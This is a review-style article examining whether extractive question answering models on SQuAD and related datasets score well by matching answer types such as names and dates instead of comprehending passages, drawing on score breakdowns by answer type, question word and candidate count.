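# Named-entity answers in extractive question answering: do they let models score well without comprehension?

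## Span-based questions, answer types and the claim at issue

In extractive question answering, a computer system receives a passage and a question and answers by marking a span, a run of consecutive words, in the passage. Researchers use the task to test reading comprehension, partly because it resembles the tests schoolchildren take and partly because a program can grade a span more easily than a free-form answer. By the end of 2018, systems had passed the human score on the best-known collection of such questions, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD).

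That score may not reflect comprehension. Many of the questions begin with "who", "when" or "where", and many of the answers are names or dates. If a passage mentions only one person, a system that can pick out people can answer a "who" question about it while ignoring the rest of the text.

### How a system marks a span

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate the task in *SQuAD* with a meteorology passage that describes precipitation as a product of "the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct span is "gravity". A person might find the phrase "falls under gravity" and then work out that "under", which usually indicates a location, indicates a cause here.

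Most systems choose a span by scoring its two ends. *BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used language model of the same name, gives a simple version. The model turns each word i of the input into a vector Tᵢ, a list of numbers that represents the word in its surroundings. Training on questions and answers adds two more vectors, S for starts and E for ends. The start score of word i is the dot product S·Tᵢ, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the start scores of all the words into probabilities:

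P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S·Tⱼ)

End probabilities come from the same formula with E in place of S. A span from word i to word j scores S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the system outputs the highest-scoring span that does not end before it starts. Suppose "under" has a start score of 4, and "gravity" has a start score of 5 and an end score of 6. Then "under gravity" scores 10 and "gravity" scores 11, so the system answers "gravity".

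The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes training as maximising the log-likelihood of the correct start and end positions. This objective does not depend on how the model finds them. If the answers to "when" questions in the training data are nearly always dates, a model can increase this likelihood by raising the scores of all dates whenever it receives a "when" question. It may or may not also learn to connect a date with the right event.

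### The datasets

For SQuAD, paid online workers wrote questions while looking at a paragraph from Wikipedia. They had about four minutes to ask up to five questions and highlight the answer to each. The interface reminded them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. SQuAD 1.1 contains about 100,000 of these questions, each with an answer in its paragraph. *Two Kinds of Recall* (2023) describes many of them as "entity-centric", meaning that the question mentions one entity and the answer contains a related one.

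Four other datasets matter for the debate:

- SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced, adds 53,775 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not.
- For NewsQA, as Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, explain, workers wrote questions from the headline and summary of a CNN article, and other workers marked the answers in the full text.
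- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, pairs questions by trivia enthusiasts with web pages and Wikipedia articles that the researchers gathered afterwards.
- Natural Questions, from Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages, on which annotators marked a long answer (usually a paragraph) and, where possible, a short one.

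SQuAD's question writers could see the answer, which made it easy to borrow wording from the paragraph, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that they often did. Real queries avoid this problem, but they can still signal the type of their answer. One of the filters for Natural Questions selects queries that begin with "who", "when" or "where" followed by certain verbs, and the short answers are typically entities.

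### Exact match and F1

Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the predicted span equals a reference answer, once the grading program has removed punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the fraction of the predicted words that are in the reference, with recall, the fraction of the reference words that are in the prediction:

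F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system marks "monsoon trough". After the program drops "the", the reference has four words. Both predicted words are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while the exact-match score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions. For an unanswerable question, a system gets 1 on both measures for declining to answer and 0 for giving any answer.

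Some researchers, including Sen and Saffari (2020) in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, prefer F1 because it gives partial credit for near-misses of this sort. For example, "Charles III" earns 0.8 when the reference is "King Charles III". Near-misses also affect the comparison with people. The best BERT system reached 87.4 EM and 93.2 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set, against 82.3 and 91.2 for humans. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues compared one worker's answers with those of others, most mismatches came from including or omitting inessential words, and few from real disagreement about the answer. A system can therefore exceed the human score by learning where annotators usually start and end a span.

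### Answer types, candidates and shortcuts

A named entity is a person, place, organisation or other thing that a text refers to by name. Named entity recognition (NER) software finds such names and labels each with a type. Many of these programs also label dates and quantities, which affects counts of "entity answers". "Gravity" is neither a name nor a date, so a search for named entities does not help with the meteorology question. *PAQ* (2021), which used an NER program to collect likely answers from passages, notes that the program picks up unsuitable names and misses answers outside its list of types.

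The expected answer type is the kind of thing a question asks for. "Who" and "when" usually determine it, but after "what" or "which" it depends on the noun that follows, as in "which city". In *Boosting Question Answering by Deep Entity Recognition*, Przybyła (2016) built a question answering system for Polish in which 176 fixed patterns classified 36% of the training questions with about 95% precision. The rest needed further analysis.

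A question can specify a coarse answer type, such as a person in "Who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?", or a fine one, such as a politician in "Which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009?" Both examples come from Joshi and colleagues, who checked 200 TriviaQA questions by hand and found a fine-grained type in 73.5% and a coarse one in 15.5%.

A candidate is a span in the passage whose type fits the expected answer type. A more specific type leaves fewer candidates. Przybyła gives the example of a question about an exiled European monarch who returned home to become prime minister. A system that looks for people must consider everyone in the text, while one that looks for monarchs can ignore most of them if it has the information that Simeon II was a tsar and that tsars are monarchs.

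Type matching means choosing a span because its type fits the question. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, describe a "when" question about the magazine *Scholastic*. To answer it as intended, a reader must connect "come out" in the question with "begun" in the passage and recognise that several phrases refer to the same publication. But the passage contains only one time expression, "September 1876", so a system can answer correctly by finding a date. Type matching is therefore a shortcut here, meaning a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without using the ability the dataset is meant to test.

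Type matching is not enough when there are several candidates of the right type. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give this example from SQuAD: "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches generally. A later sentence lists examples, with dates in brackets: Krasinski Palace (1677–1683), Wilanow Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692).

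A full reading would combine the two sentences, since only the first shows that the bracketed dates refer to building. The shortcut skips this step. It first limits the answer to a time, because the question asks "when", and this leaves three candidates. It then uses context matching, which means choosing a span because it is near words from the question, to select the dates beside "St. Kazimierz Church". Context matching alone would not have been enough, because it does not determine which of the nearby words to mark. Together, the two rules give "1688–1692", and Weissenborn and colleagues used the combination to guide the design of deliberately simple systems.

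Rajpurkar and colleagues took the same shortcut into account when they designed SQuAD 2.0. They required the paragraph for each unanswerable question to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. If the question is "What company was founded in 1992?" and the paragraph mentions no company, a system can tell from types alone that there is no answer. They cite an earlier dataset in which 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer in the text, which made them easy to spot.

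### What guessing by type would score

Some simple arithmetic shows how much type matching could achieve by itself. Imagine a reader who knows the expected answer type, can find every candidate in the passage, and picks one at random. With n candidates, one of which is correct, the chance of a right answer is 1/n. Over a set of N questions, the reader's expected accuracy is the mean of these chances:

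expected accuracy = (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_N) / N

Five questions might have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 6 candidates. The *Scholastic* question could be one of the two with a single candidate, and the St. Kazimierz question the one with three.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of a right answer (1/n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 |
| **Mean** | **0.60** |

The reader can expect to get 60% right. Calculating from the average number of candidates, 2.6, would wrongly give 1/2.6, or 38%. Questions with a single candidate raise the expected accuracy sharply, so a dataset can have many alternatives on average and still be easy to guess. The number of candidates also varies with the question word. *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* (2019) notes that "when" questions tend to have fewer potential answers than "what" questions.

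The formula assumes that the correct answer is always among the candidates. When it is missing, the chance of guessing it is zero, so if an NER program can find the answers to only half the questions in a dataset, a score of 60% on that half becomes 30% overall. For each TriviaQA question, a baseline from Joshi and colleagues picked at random from the entities that the supplied Wikipedia pages were about, excluding any mentioned in the question. Each question had 1.8 pages on average, so there were very few entities to choose from, but the baseline scored only 12.7% EM on the test set. It did well when the answer was available, but even a perfect choice from the same entities would have scored just 16.3%, because the answer was usually not among them.

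In another respect, the formula underestimates how well shortcuts work, because it describes a reader who uses only answer types. Adding context matching raises the chance of a correct answer to the St. Kazimierz question from one in three to near certainty, and still involves very little reading.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that models can do well on SQuAD by learning context and type matching, and that they remain far from true language understanding. Sen and Saffari also warn that good performance does not mean good understanding. Such arguments combine three claims that need different evidence.

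**A question can be solved by type.** This claim is about the question and its passage, so researchers can check it without running a model. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, check it with an NER program. They call a question a shortcut example for type matching if its answer is the only named entity of its type in the passage, and an anti-shortcut example if the passage contains others of that type. They leave out questions whose answers are not named entities. The method is easy to reproduce, but it depends on the program's labels. It also uses the type of the correct answer, which a system has to infer from the question, and that inference is not simple for many "what" questions.

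The claim that a model solves a question by answer type is about the model's behaviour, and a right answer does not establish it. A careful reader would mark "September 1876", but so would a system that only looks for dates. Evidence has to come from cases where the two would differ, such as when the passage contains a second date or most of the question is missing. Lai and colleagues consider a model to have learned a shortcut when it gets most shortcut questions right but does worse on questions that need more demanding skills. That test is fairly weak on its own, because passages with more candidates may also be longer or harder in other ways. Comparing versions of the same question with and without a competing candidate is more convincing.

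Testing the claim that a score overstates comprehension requires an estimate of how the model would do without the shortcut. Suppose 40 of 100 questions can be answered from the answer type alone, and a model gets 95% of those right. If it also gets 85% of the other 60 right, its overall score is 89%, only four points above its score on the questions where type is not enough. If it gets 40% of the other 60 right, its overall score is 62%, and the gap is 22 points. The shortcut works on the same share of questions in both cases, so that share cannot by itself show how misleading a score is. Evidence that a model uses answer types cannot show this either, because the model may also be able to answer without them.

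One could reasonably object to calling type matching a shortcut, because knowing that "who" asks for a person is part of understanding a question. People rely on type matching when they skim a page for a name, and systems can get it wrong. Weissenborn and colleagues found that a poor understanding of answer types was a prominent source of error in their own system. When asked which religion the Yuan had discouraged in order to support Buddhism, for example, it answered "Tibetan" instead of "Taoism". The objection is stronger for finer types, because recognising a tsar as a monarch takes knowledge of the world as well as of language.

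The objection is right about what type matching involves, but it does not show that a correct answer reflects anything more. A system that answers the *Scholastic* question by finding the only date in the passage would give the same answer if asked when the magazine closed. It has understood that the question is about a time, but its answer is no evidence that it has understood which event the question is about or what the passage says happened in September 1876.

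## How many answers are named entities, and how scores differ by question type

Type matching can help only with questions whose answers belong to a recognisable type, and the easiest types to recognise are names and dates. In SQuAD, only about a third of answers are names, and "what" questions, by far the most common kind, often ask for something else.

### Answer types in SQuAD and other datasets

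Rajpurkar and colleagues used software to sort the answers in SQuAD's development set, which models do not train on. The software first separated out dates and other numbers. It then used grammatical structure to distinguish noun phrases, adjective phrases, verb phrases and clauses, and NER labels to divide the proper nouns into persons, locations and other entities. *FQuAD* (d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues, 2020) and *PQuAD* (Darvishi, Shahbodagh and colleagues, 2022) applied similar methods to French and Persian datasets modelled on SQuAD. The table gives the percentage of answers of each type.

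| Answer type | SQuAD 1.1 | FQuAD | PQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Location | 4.4 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| Other name | 15.3 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Date | 8.9 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Other number | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Verb phrase | 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Clause | 3.7 | – | – |
| Other | 2.7 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| **All names** | **32.6** | **42.5** | **38.5** |
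| **Names, dates and numbers** | **52.4** | **63.4** | **62.1** |

Names alone make up less than half of the answers in all three datasets, but names, dates and other numbers together make up more than half. The reported share of "entity answers" in SQuAD can therefore differ by 20 percentage points depending on whether dates and other numbers are counted. *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation* counts them when it gives the share of named entities as 52.4%.

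The count also depends on the software. Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, ran an NER program on the same development set and found entity answers to only 41.2% of the questions, even with dates and numbers included. Persons came to 9.0%, compared with 12.9% in Rajpurkar and colleagues' count. One likely reason is that they counted every proper noun phrase as an entity, whether or not the NER program had a label for it.

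More of TriviaQA's answers are names. Joshi and colleagues classed 32% of the answers that are Wikipedia article titles as persons and 23% as locations, though they note that some titles are ordinary words such as "barber" and "soup". *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020) describes a manual check of 200 TriviaQA questions, in which 36% of the answers were persons or organisations, 26% were locations and 38% were something else.

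For Natural Questions, there is only an upper limit on the share of answers that are names. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) used a Google program to look for names in each example and found at least one in 77% of the development questions that have short answers. The figure for TriviaQA was 85%. But when the answer contained no name, they searched the question and then the title of the source document. A question that mentions Clara Barton would count even if its answer were a common noun, so the true share could be much lower.

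### Why "what" is the weak case

*JaQuAD* (So, Byun and colleagues, 2022) compares its Japanese dataset with SQuAD and reports that 49.4% of SQuAD questions ask "what" or "which", 10.3% "how", 10.0% "who", 6.6% "when", 4.1% "where" and 1.5% "why". The remaining 18.1% take other forms.

These shares limit how many "what" and "which" questions can have names as answers. Names answer 32.6% of all questions. If every "who" and "where" question had a name as its answer, those questions would account for 14.1 points, leaving 18.5. If all the remaining names answered "what" or "which" questions, they would cover 18.5/49.4, or 37%, of them.

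The limit is a little higher in practice, because "who" and "where" questions do not always have names as answers either. In an example from Rajpurkar and colleagues, the answer to "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" is "Students". Another of their questions is about where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

Answers to "what" questions vary much more. The answer to "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is a name, David Bevington. But the answer to a question about a form of precipitation other than rain, snow and hail is "graupel", and the answer to "What is the evaluator called in a breed show?" is "a judge". The last question asks for a person, but an NER program that lists the people in the passage would miss the answer.

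Sorting questions by expected answer type shows the same mixture. Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, trained a classifier to sort questions into five types: people and groups, locations, numbers, descriptions, and a broad "entity" class. In SQuAD's development set, 21.0% of questions asked for a person or group and 10.5% for a location. These shares are roughly double those of questions beginning with "who" and "where", so many "what" and "which" questions must also ask for people and places. The largest class was "entity" (27.6%), which covers animals, foods, diseases and colours, most of which have no proper names. NewsQA had more questions about people and groups (32.2%) and fewer in the "entity" class (16.9%).

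A "what" question can indicate quite precisely what type of answer it needs, such as a food or a disease, even when the answer is not a name. A system could still use type matching on such questions, but it would need to recognise these types as well as people, and we could not detect this shortcut by counting named entities.

### Scores by answer type

If models rely on recognising names and dates, they should score higher when the answers are names or dates. The first model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD fits this expectation. It was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighed hand-designed features of each possible span, and it scored 51.0 F1 overall. The table compares its F1 scores with those of CamemBERT, a French language model related to BERT, which d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues trained on FQuAD.

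| Answer type | SQuAD: logistic regression | SQuAD: people | FQuAD: CamemBERT | FQuAD: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 72.1 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 92.6 |
| Other number | 62.5 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| Person | 56.2 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Location | 55.4 | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.0 |
| Other name | 52.2 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Common noun phrase | 46.5 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| Adjective phrase | 37.9 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
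| Verb phrase | 31.2 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 87.7 |

The logistic regression scored 41 points lower on verb phrases than on dates, while people scored 11.5 points lower. Rajpurkar and colleagues say the regression does well on dates and numbers because there are few plausible candidates and most of the answers are a single word. Other named entities have more plausible candidates in the passage, but their grammatical labels still make them fairly easy to pick out.

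Most of this difference disappears in the stronger model. The logistic regression scored 9.7 points higher on persons than on common noun phrases, while CamemBERT scored only 1.2 points higher, a smaller gap than the 3.6 points for humans on the same dataset. Similarly, on PQuAD, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa scored 88.7 on proper nouns and 88.0 on common nouns, while humans scored 86.2 and 84.9. The datasets differ in language as well as in the models tested, so better models may not account for all of the change. But this kind of test clearly doesn't always produce a large advantage on names.

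Question types also don't always rank in the expected order by score. So and colleagues found that a Japanese BERT model did best on dates and times, followed by persons, and they suggest that these types have fewer plausible candidates. But the model scored lower on locations than on objects, even though "object" is the broad category for "what" and "which" questions.

### Scores by question word

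Studies of SQuAD usually group questions by their first word, because this doesn't require labelling the answers. Early neural models consistently did best on "when" questions. *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) reports this pattern and attributes the difficulty of "why" questions to the variety of phrases that can answer them. *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (2016) and *Exploring Question Understanding and Adaptation in Neural-Network-Based Question Answering* (2017) also report strong results on "when" questions and weak results on "why" questions.

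Correia, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever*, compared two models that differed in design but had almost the same overall score. Both did best on "when" questions and also did well on "how long" and "how many". The researchers attribute this to months, years and quantities being easy to distinguish from the rest of a text, whereas almost any sentence could answer a "why" question. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System* (2023) found a similar pattern in a system that writes its answers instead of marking them in the text, with the lowest F1 on "why" and "how" questions.

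The FQuAD breakdown is more informative because it includes human scores for each question word. The French word "que" covers both "what" and "which".

| Question word | CamemBERT EM | People EM | CamemBERT F1 | People F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many | 87.8 | 82.1 | 96.3 | 93.3 |
| When | 83.3 | 78.3 | 96.1 | 92.6 |
| Who | 87.7 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| Where | 74.3 | 66.5 | 92.7 | 88.4 |
| What (que) | 76.6 | 77.6 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
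| Why | 61.9 | 56.8 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| How | 70.5 | 70.1 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

CamemBERT scored 21.4 points higher on "when" questions than on "why" questions in exact match, but only 4.6 points higher in F1. For people who read the passage, the differences were almost the same, at 21.5 and 4.5. This suggests that the exact-match gap comes mainly from how annotators mark their answers, so it is not good evidence that the model can find dates but cannot follow reasons.

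A student project on SQuAD illustrates the same problem in English. For a piece of coursework at the University of Texas at Austin, Chang, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, and obtained these scores:

| Question word | EM | F1 | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 87.2 | 91.1 | 696 |
| Who | 84.0 | 87.4 | 1,096 |
| How | 75.3 | 85.1 | 1,090 |
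| What | 73.7 | 83.1 | 4,767 |
| Where | 69.8 | 82.5 | 433 |
| Why | 51.7 | 74.9 | 151 |
| All questions | 76.2 | 84.6 | 10,570 |

Chang describes the 35.5-point exact-match gap between "when" and "why" questions as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But the gap is 16.2 points in F1, and there are no human scores, so we can't tell how much of it careful readers would also show.

"Where" questions are hard to explain with a simple account based on entities. They ask for a place, which an NER program can often find, yet their exact-match (EM) score is below both the average and the score for "what" questions. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) tested another model on a version of SQuAD with misleading sentences added, and "where" (62.5 EM) was again slightly below "what" (63.7). In FQuAD, people scored only 66.5 EM on "where" questions but 88.4 F1, so they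 usually marked overlapping text but disagreed about how much of it to include.

### A model trained only on entity answers

One result appears to show directly that entity answers are easier. In *Unsupervised Question Answering by Cloze Translation*, Lewis, Denoyer and Riedel divided SQuAD questions by whether an NER program labelled the correct answer as an entity, with dates and numbers included as entities. Their best model scored 64.5 F1 on questions with entity answers and 47.9 on the others. BiDAF, an older model without BERT's pre-training on large amounts of text, scored 58.9 and 23.0.

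The training data make these gaps hard to interpret. To train a model without any human-written questions about the passages, the researchers took paragraphs from Wikipedia, used an NER program to choose an entity in each as the answer, and extracted the clause around it. They replaced the answer with a blank, as in "the Paris Sevens became the last stop on the calendar in ____", and a translation model then turned the clause into a question.

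Every correct answer that the models saw in training was therefore an entity, never a common noun or a verb phrase, and this alone may explain their low scores on such answers. The difference between the two models is consistent with this, since they were only 5.6 points apart on entity answers but 24.9 points apart on the rest. The researchers attribute the better model's performance to BERT's pre-training, which would let it generalise from entities to other phrases that play a similar role in a sentence. A fairer test of whether entity answers are easier would use models trained on all kinds of answer, and for CamemBERT and XLM-RoBERTa the advantage of names over common nouns was only about one point.

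Two other comparisons in the same work are relevant to type matching. In the first, the researchers chose the training answers from all noun phrases instead of only entities. This raised coverage of SQuAD answers from 52.4% to 84.2%, but F1 fell by an average of 8.9 points in otherwise equivalent models. Passages contained an average of 33 noun phrases but only 14 entities, and the researchers suggest that the shorter list of candidates helped the models.

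The second comparison concerns the question word. In one version of the training data, the "questions" were scrambled fragments with a random question word at the front, so the word gave no information about the answer's type. A BERT model trained on these fragments reached 42.1 F1. When the researchers chose a question word to fit the answer, such as "when" for a date, the score rose to 46.1. The matching question word added 4 points, but most of the score did not depend on it. A general preference for entities, combined with context matching, could explain the rest.

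### Answer length, boundaries and training frequency

Answer length varies with question type. Lyu and colleagues found that answers in SQuAD's training set averaged 2.1 words for number questions, 2.8 for people and for locations, 3.0 for the "entity" class and 5.8 for descriptions. Longer answers give a system more chances to start or stop at the wrong word. The Match-LSTM model scored about 67 EM and 72 F1 on single-word answers, but about 30 EM and 55 F1 on answers of more than nine words.

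Length can therefore explain part of the gap between "when" and "why". It is a poor explanation for the gap between "who" and "what", because answers about people are on average only 0.2 words shorter than answers in the "entity" class. In a study by So and colleagues, scores were lower on answers of one or two tokens (words or parts of words) than on answers of three or four, so short answers are not always easier. Models can also learn from their training data to prefer a certain answer length, which is a separate shortcut.

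Even a short answer can have disputed boundaries. For example, D'Hoffschmidt and colleagues note that "May 1804", "in May 1804" and "1804" are all acceptable answers to a question about when Napoleon was crowned. Of the answers given by Dynamic Coattention Networks, 62.2% matched a reference answer exactly and 16.3% shared no words with one. Boundary choices matter most for the remaining 21.5%, which partly overlapped with a reference answer.

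Faulty reference answers cause some of the complete failures too. *SberQuAD* (2019), which describes a Russian dataset, analyses 100 questions on which every model scored zero F1. The reference answer was incomplete in 29% of these cases and wrong in 14%, and the question was vague in 19%. Only a quarter of the failures were due to linguistic difficulties such as reasoning, paraphrase or working out what a pronoun refers to.

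Models may also do worse on "why" questions because they see few of them in training. Lyu and colleagues tested how much training frequency matters by training models on one question type at a time, with up to 8,000 examples each. The models learned to answer number questions mainly from number questions, and adding more examples of any other type helped only slightly. Similarly, So and colleagues suspect that their model did poorly on questions about causes and manner because it had too little data on them. Together, these questions make up 1.5% of their dataset.

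Models do better on "when" questions than on "what" questions, even though "what" is the most common question word in SQuAD and "when" is one of the rarer ones, so frequency does not explain the main pattern. Chang gave errors on "why" questions five times the usual weight in training to compensate for their rarity. Exact match on "why" rose from 51.7 to 54.3, or about four more correct answers out of 151.

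### The number of competing names

Type matching depends most on the number of candidates, and Rondeau and Hazen examined the effect of that number more closely than a breakdown by question word can. They collected answers from six systems, single and combined versions of BiDAF and two other neural models. They called a question easy if all six gave an exact match and hard if none gave even a partial match. Of SQuAD's development questions, 55.6% were easy and 4.1% were hard.

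When the answer was a named entity, including dates and numbers, 72.1% of questions were easy, compared with 44.4% when it was not. Dates were the easiest type at 83.4%, followed by numbers at 73.5%, persons at 69.7%, locations at 69.0% and organisations at 63.2%.

Rondeau and Hazen also measured how well each feature of a question separated one group from another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the answer was an entity scored 0.63 for separating easy questions from the rest, but only 0.54 for separating hard ones. Questions with entity answers were thus more likely to get exact matches from every model, but not much less likely to end in complete failure. We would expect this if a good part of the advantage comes from entities having clear boundaries.

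Among questions with entity answers, the share of easy ones fell as the number of entities of the same type in the passage rose. This number also separated hard questions from the rest with a score of 0.62. Disagreements about where an answer starts and ends cannot easily explain this result, because hard questions are those on which no system marked any of the right words. Difficult prose does not seem to explain it either, because readability measures predicted success barely better than chance.

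Correia and colleagues found that both of their models did worst on the shortest passages, even though shorter passages should contain fewer competing names. They suggest that a short passage offers fewer opportunities for simple "who" and "when" questions, so the annotators had to write more elaborate ones. The number of candidate answers may therefore be related to the kind of question as well as to the chance of guessing correctly.

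Statistical controls can deal with some of these overlaps. Looking only at questions linked to a person, Gor and colleagues used several features at once to predict whether a system would answer correctly, including the number of people mentioned and how similar the question's wording was to the evidence. With the other features held constant, questions beginning with "who" had about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer in Natural Questions and about 1.3 times in TriviaQA, though the statistical evidence was weaker for TriviaQA. Their model did not include answer length or the number of candidates, so it remains unclear why "who" helps.

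Rondeau and Hazen inferred from the overall pattern of successes and failures that the systems act as if they use type matching to find acceptable spans and then context matching to choose among them. They doubt the models literally follow these steps. Errors in other work fit this description. Even the completely wrong answers from Dynamic Coattention Networks tended to be of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question.

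These patterns show that models are sensitive to answer types and to competition between candidate answers, but a system that understood most of a passage could produce them too. Such a system would also tend to name a person when it got a "who" question wrong, and it would have fewer plausible wrong answers to choose from if the passage named only one person.

Type matching and careful reading lead to different answers when the only candidate of the obvious type is wrong. In an example from Rondeau and Hazen, the question is when the Super Bowl, the American football championship, will use Roman numerals again, and the correct answer is "Super Bowl LI". The passage contains one date, 4 June 2014, when the league announced that it would suspend the numerals. All six systems gave that date as the answer. A table of scores by question word would count this as an error on a "when" question,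 without separating it from errors unrelated to answer types.

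## Simple systems built to match answer types

Some question answering systems are built with an explicit rule for matching answer types. Their scores indicate how many questions that rule can solve, alone or combined with context matching.

### Reading systems from 1999 and 2000

*Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) tested a system of the same name on reading exercises meant for American schoolchildren in grades 3 to 6. Each exercise was a short news-style story with five questions, beginning with "who", "what", "when", "where" and "why". The system only had to find the sentence that contained the answer.

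The system ranked sentences mainly by counting the words they shared with the question. For example, the answer to "Who gave books to the new library?" is in a sentence about how Thomas Jefferson helped to rebuild the library by "giving it 6,457 of his books". Both contain "books", and also "give" once the program has removed word endings. To include answer types, the system added the label ":PERSON" to every "who" question and to any sentence in which an NER program found a person, so that they had one more word in common. An optional filter gave types more weight by ranking sentences with the right label higher, even if they shared fewer words with the question.

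Counting shared words alone found the right sentence for 28% of the 300 test questions, compared with 4–5% for guessing. Adding the automatic name labels raised this to 31%. The best version reached 36%, but it also used names labelled by hand, the filter and a way of linking pronouns to names. Answer types therefore added at most eight points, and most of the score came from shared words. The labels helped with "who" and "when" questions but made little difference to "what" questions, because most of those do not ask for a person, time or place.

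Riloff and Thelen, in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests*, gave answer types a larger role. Their system, Quarc, has a separate set of handwritten rules for each of the five question words. The rules award points to each sentence, and the sentence with the most points wins. For a "who" question, a sentence gets:

- 6 points for each verb it shares with the question, and 3 for each other shared word;
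- 6 points if it contains a person's name and the question contains no name;
- 4 points if it contains the word "name" and the question contains no name;
- 4 points if it mentions a person by name or in another way, such as by occupation.

Under these rules, the sentence about Thomas Jefferson would get 9 points for "giving" and "books" and 10 for naming a person, so more than half of its score would come from the answer type. The "where" rules similarly reward known places and prepositions such as "near", and the "when" rules ignore most sentences without a time expression.

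Riloff and Thelen tested Quarc on the same 300 questions, about 60 for each question word:

| Question word | Correct sentence (%) |
|---|---|
| When | 55 |
| Where | 47 |
| Who | 41 |
| What | 28 |
| Why | 28 |
| All questions | 40 |

Word matching alone scored 27%, so the other rules added 13 points. Some of those rules have nothing to do with names or dates, such as one that looks for "because" to answer "why" questions. Still, Quarc did best on the question words with the most predictable answer types, and it scored highest on "when", as later neural models did.

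Both systems picked out a sentence but not the exact answer within it. In *Analyses for elucidating current question answering technology*, Light, Mann and colleagues (2001) studied how well one could pick the exact answer from the sentence using answer type alone. They took 165 questions from TREC-9, a public evaluation in which systems searched news articles, and 186 about stories on a Canadian news site for children. For each question, they identified the expected answer type and the answer sentence by hand, and marked everything in the sentence that had the right type. They calculated how often a random choice among the marked items would be correct. This is the 1/n calculation from the start of the report, applied to a sentence instead of a whole passage.

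The expected accuracy was 59% for TREC-9 and 61% for the children's news. It varied with the type:

| Expected answer | TREC-9 (%) | Children's news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 78 | 75 |
| Location | 70 | 68 |
| Agent (most "who" questions) | 63 | 40 |
| Noun phrase of no specific type | 33 | 25 |

One of their examples asks when Fred Smith was born, and the answer sentence says that he lived from 1823 to 1897. Both years are dates, so a system that matches only on type has an even chance of choosing the wrong one. The calculation favours type matching because it assumes that the system has already found the right sentence and made no labelling mistakes. On the children's news, simple word overlap found the right sentence only 58% of the time. If errors at the two stages were independent, the whole procedure would answer about 35% of questions exactly.

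The same design is still in use. *LiCQA* (Saha, Roy and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that classifies the expected answer type, collects entities of that type from retrieved documents and ranks them. An entity ranks higher if it appears in more of the documents and if a sentence containing it closely resembles the question. On 150 complex questions from the website WikiAnswers, the system's top-ranked answer was correct 29.3% of the time, compared with 18.4% for DrQA, a neural system from 2017. The researchers wanted a system that was fast and needed little computation, so they did not compare it with large modern models.

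### News articles in which every answer is an entity

A much larger test of entity matching came from a dataset designed to prevent shortcuts. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected CNN and Daily Mail articles and their bullet-point summaries. They made each question by replacing one entity in a bullet point with a blank, and the system had to choose the missing entity from those in the article.

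The researchers replaced every entity with an arbitrary marker to stop systems from relying on background knowledge. For example, Jeremy Clarkson became "ent212" and the BBC became "ent381". The researchers wrote that performance on the resulting questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

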